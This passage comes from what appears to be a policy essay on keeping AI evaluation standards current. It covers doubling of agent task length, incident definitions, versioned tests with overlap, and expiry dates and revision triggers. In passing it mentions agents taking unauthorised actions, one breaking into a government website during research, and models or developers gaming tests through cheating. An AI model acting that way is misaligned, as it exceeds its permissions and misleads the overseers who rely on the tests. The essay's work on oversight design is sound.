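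| Time to write the standard | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 23 times |

METR's curve for success rates shows how this affects a test. Suppose the committee chooses tasks that the best agent completes half the time, and success falls with task length as in the earlier example (k = 1). The best agent will complete 90% of them once its time horizon is nine times as long, which takes log₂ 9 = 3.2 doublings, or about 13 months. After three years, it will complete 99.8% of them. The test would stop distinguishing between the best agents almost two years before publication.

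The time horizon has the faults described earlier, and the trend could slow, so 512 is too uncertain to treat as a forecast. Even at the slower rate, the test would be far too easy by the time it became official. The calculation applies only to the parts of a standard that depend on what AI can do. For example, a rule that companies must report an incident within three days doesn't become outdated because agents can work for longer.

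### Definitions before grades

Standards bodies can therefore fix the slow-changing parts of a measure first and leave the rest open.

| Part of the measure | What makes it outdated | When to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of incidents and near misses | New kinds of AI system | Now, with occasional revision |
| Facts to report and logs to keep | New kinds of AI system | Now |
| Test tasks | Better models, often within about a year | In numbered versions |
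| Boundaries between grades | Most systems reaching the same grade | After independent raters agree on results |
| Legal thresholds | Failure of the test behind them | Last, with an expiry date |

Computer security offers an encouraging example. In 1999, the non-profit MITRE began a public list that gave every known software flaw an identifier, without rating its severity. The CVSS severity scores and the EPSS predictions of attacks came years later. Because the identifiers stayed the same, researchers could apply each new score to old flaws and compare the scores. If the list had depended on the first severity score, every change to that score would have damaged the record.

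An AI incident list could work the same way. Each entry would give an identifier, the model version, what the system did, how long the developer took to notice and whether anything stopped it. Reviewers could then rate the same entries again when they had a better severity scale. American agencies defined a "control incident" in October 2026, which is a step toward such a list, but the definition is too new to show results.

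Definitions can also miss events that nobody foresaw. A committee in 2022 would probably not have thought of an agent that breaks into a government website while doing research. Reports should include a plain description of what happened, so that events outside every category are still recorded.

### Version numbers and overlap

Tests will change often, so readers need to know which version produced a result. The Orange Book's interpretations changed the meaning of the C2 rating without changing its label, but the severity score for software flaws has had numbered versions since its early years. Version numbers prevent confusion, but they don't make results comparable. Many flaws scored higher under version 3 than under version 2, though the flaws hadn't changed.

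Keeping the old version in use for a while solves much of this problem. The American government's database of software flaws showed version 2 and version 3 scores side by side for years, so users could see how the change of version affected each flaw's score. It stopped producing version 2 scores for new flaws only in 2022.

If the old and new measures are both used for a period, analysts can also continue the old series. In this invented example, evaluators replace a test of unauthorised actions with a harder one and run both in 2026.

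| Year | Failures on the old test | Failures on the new test | Estimate on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | – | 20% |
| 2026 | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| 2027 | – | 24% | 12% |

The last estimate is 15% × 24/30 = 12%, so failures probably fell by a fifth. Without the overlap, readers would see the failure rate go from 15% to 24% and conclude that agents had become more dangerous. Statistical agencies use overlaps in much the same way to join old and new price indexes.

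The method assumes that the ratio between the two tests would have stayed the same, which may not hold if developers have learned to pass only one of them. Running both tests on several models would help to check this, because the ratio should be similar for all of them. Running two tests also takes more time, which is a problem for evaluators who get only four or five days with a new model, but they could run a small sample of the old test's tasks.

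### Expiry dates and triggers

Euro NCAP, the European counterpart to the American crash-test programmes, labels its star ratings as expired after six years. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005 and none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017 under newer rules. Fiat had gone on selling much the same car while other cars and the tests improved. An expiry date warns buyers that an old rating may no longer mean much, even if nobody has paid for a new test.

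Six years would be far too long for AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a certificate for a high-risk system can last four or five years, although a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. This exception matters because an AI product may change every few weeks, but it doesn't cover cases where the product stays the same and attackers discover a new way to misuse it.

The Orange Book programme also had a procedure for products that changed, the Rating Maintenance Phase. Trained vendor employees could check the changes and extend a rating to a new version, which was cheaper than a full evaluation. This kept some products' ratings current but did nothing about requirements that customers didn't want. An expiry date for the requirements themselves would have forced the programme to justify them again.

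If a standard has an expiry date, it may lapse before its replacement is ready, leaving companies with no common rule. Companies that dislike the standard therefore have a reason to delay the replacement. One remedy is to keep the old version in force for a limited time but mark its results as out of date.

A body can also decide in advance which events will trigger a revision. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, required new tests whenever the effective computing used to train a model had grown fourfold. The rule set when to retest a model but not when to replace the tests. California requires a state department to review some definitions in its AI law every year from 2027 and recommend changes. The European Commission can change the computing threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models without a new law. Neither arrangement has a long enough record to judge, and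 both let officials decide that nothing needs to change.

Triggers for a test could be more specific. For example, evaluators might have to start work on a new version when three developers score above 90%, when two independent teams disagree about more than a tenth of the results, or when a model's grade depends on how cheating is scored. METR's test would have met the last condition in June 2026. Writing the rule beforehand matters because developers who have seen their grades will judge the test by how well they did.
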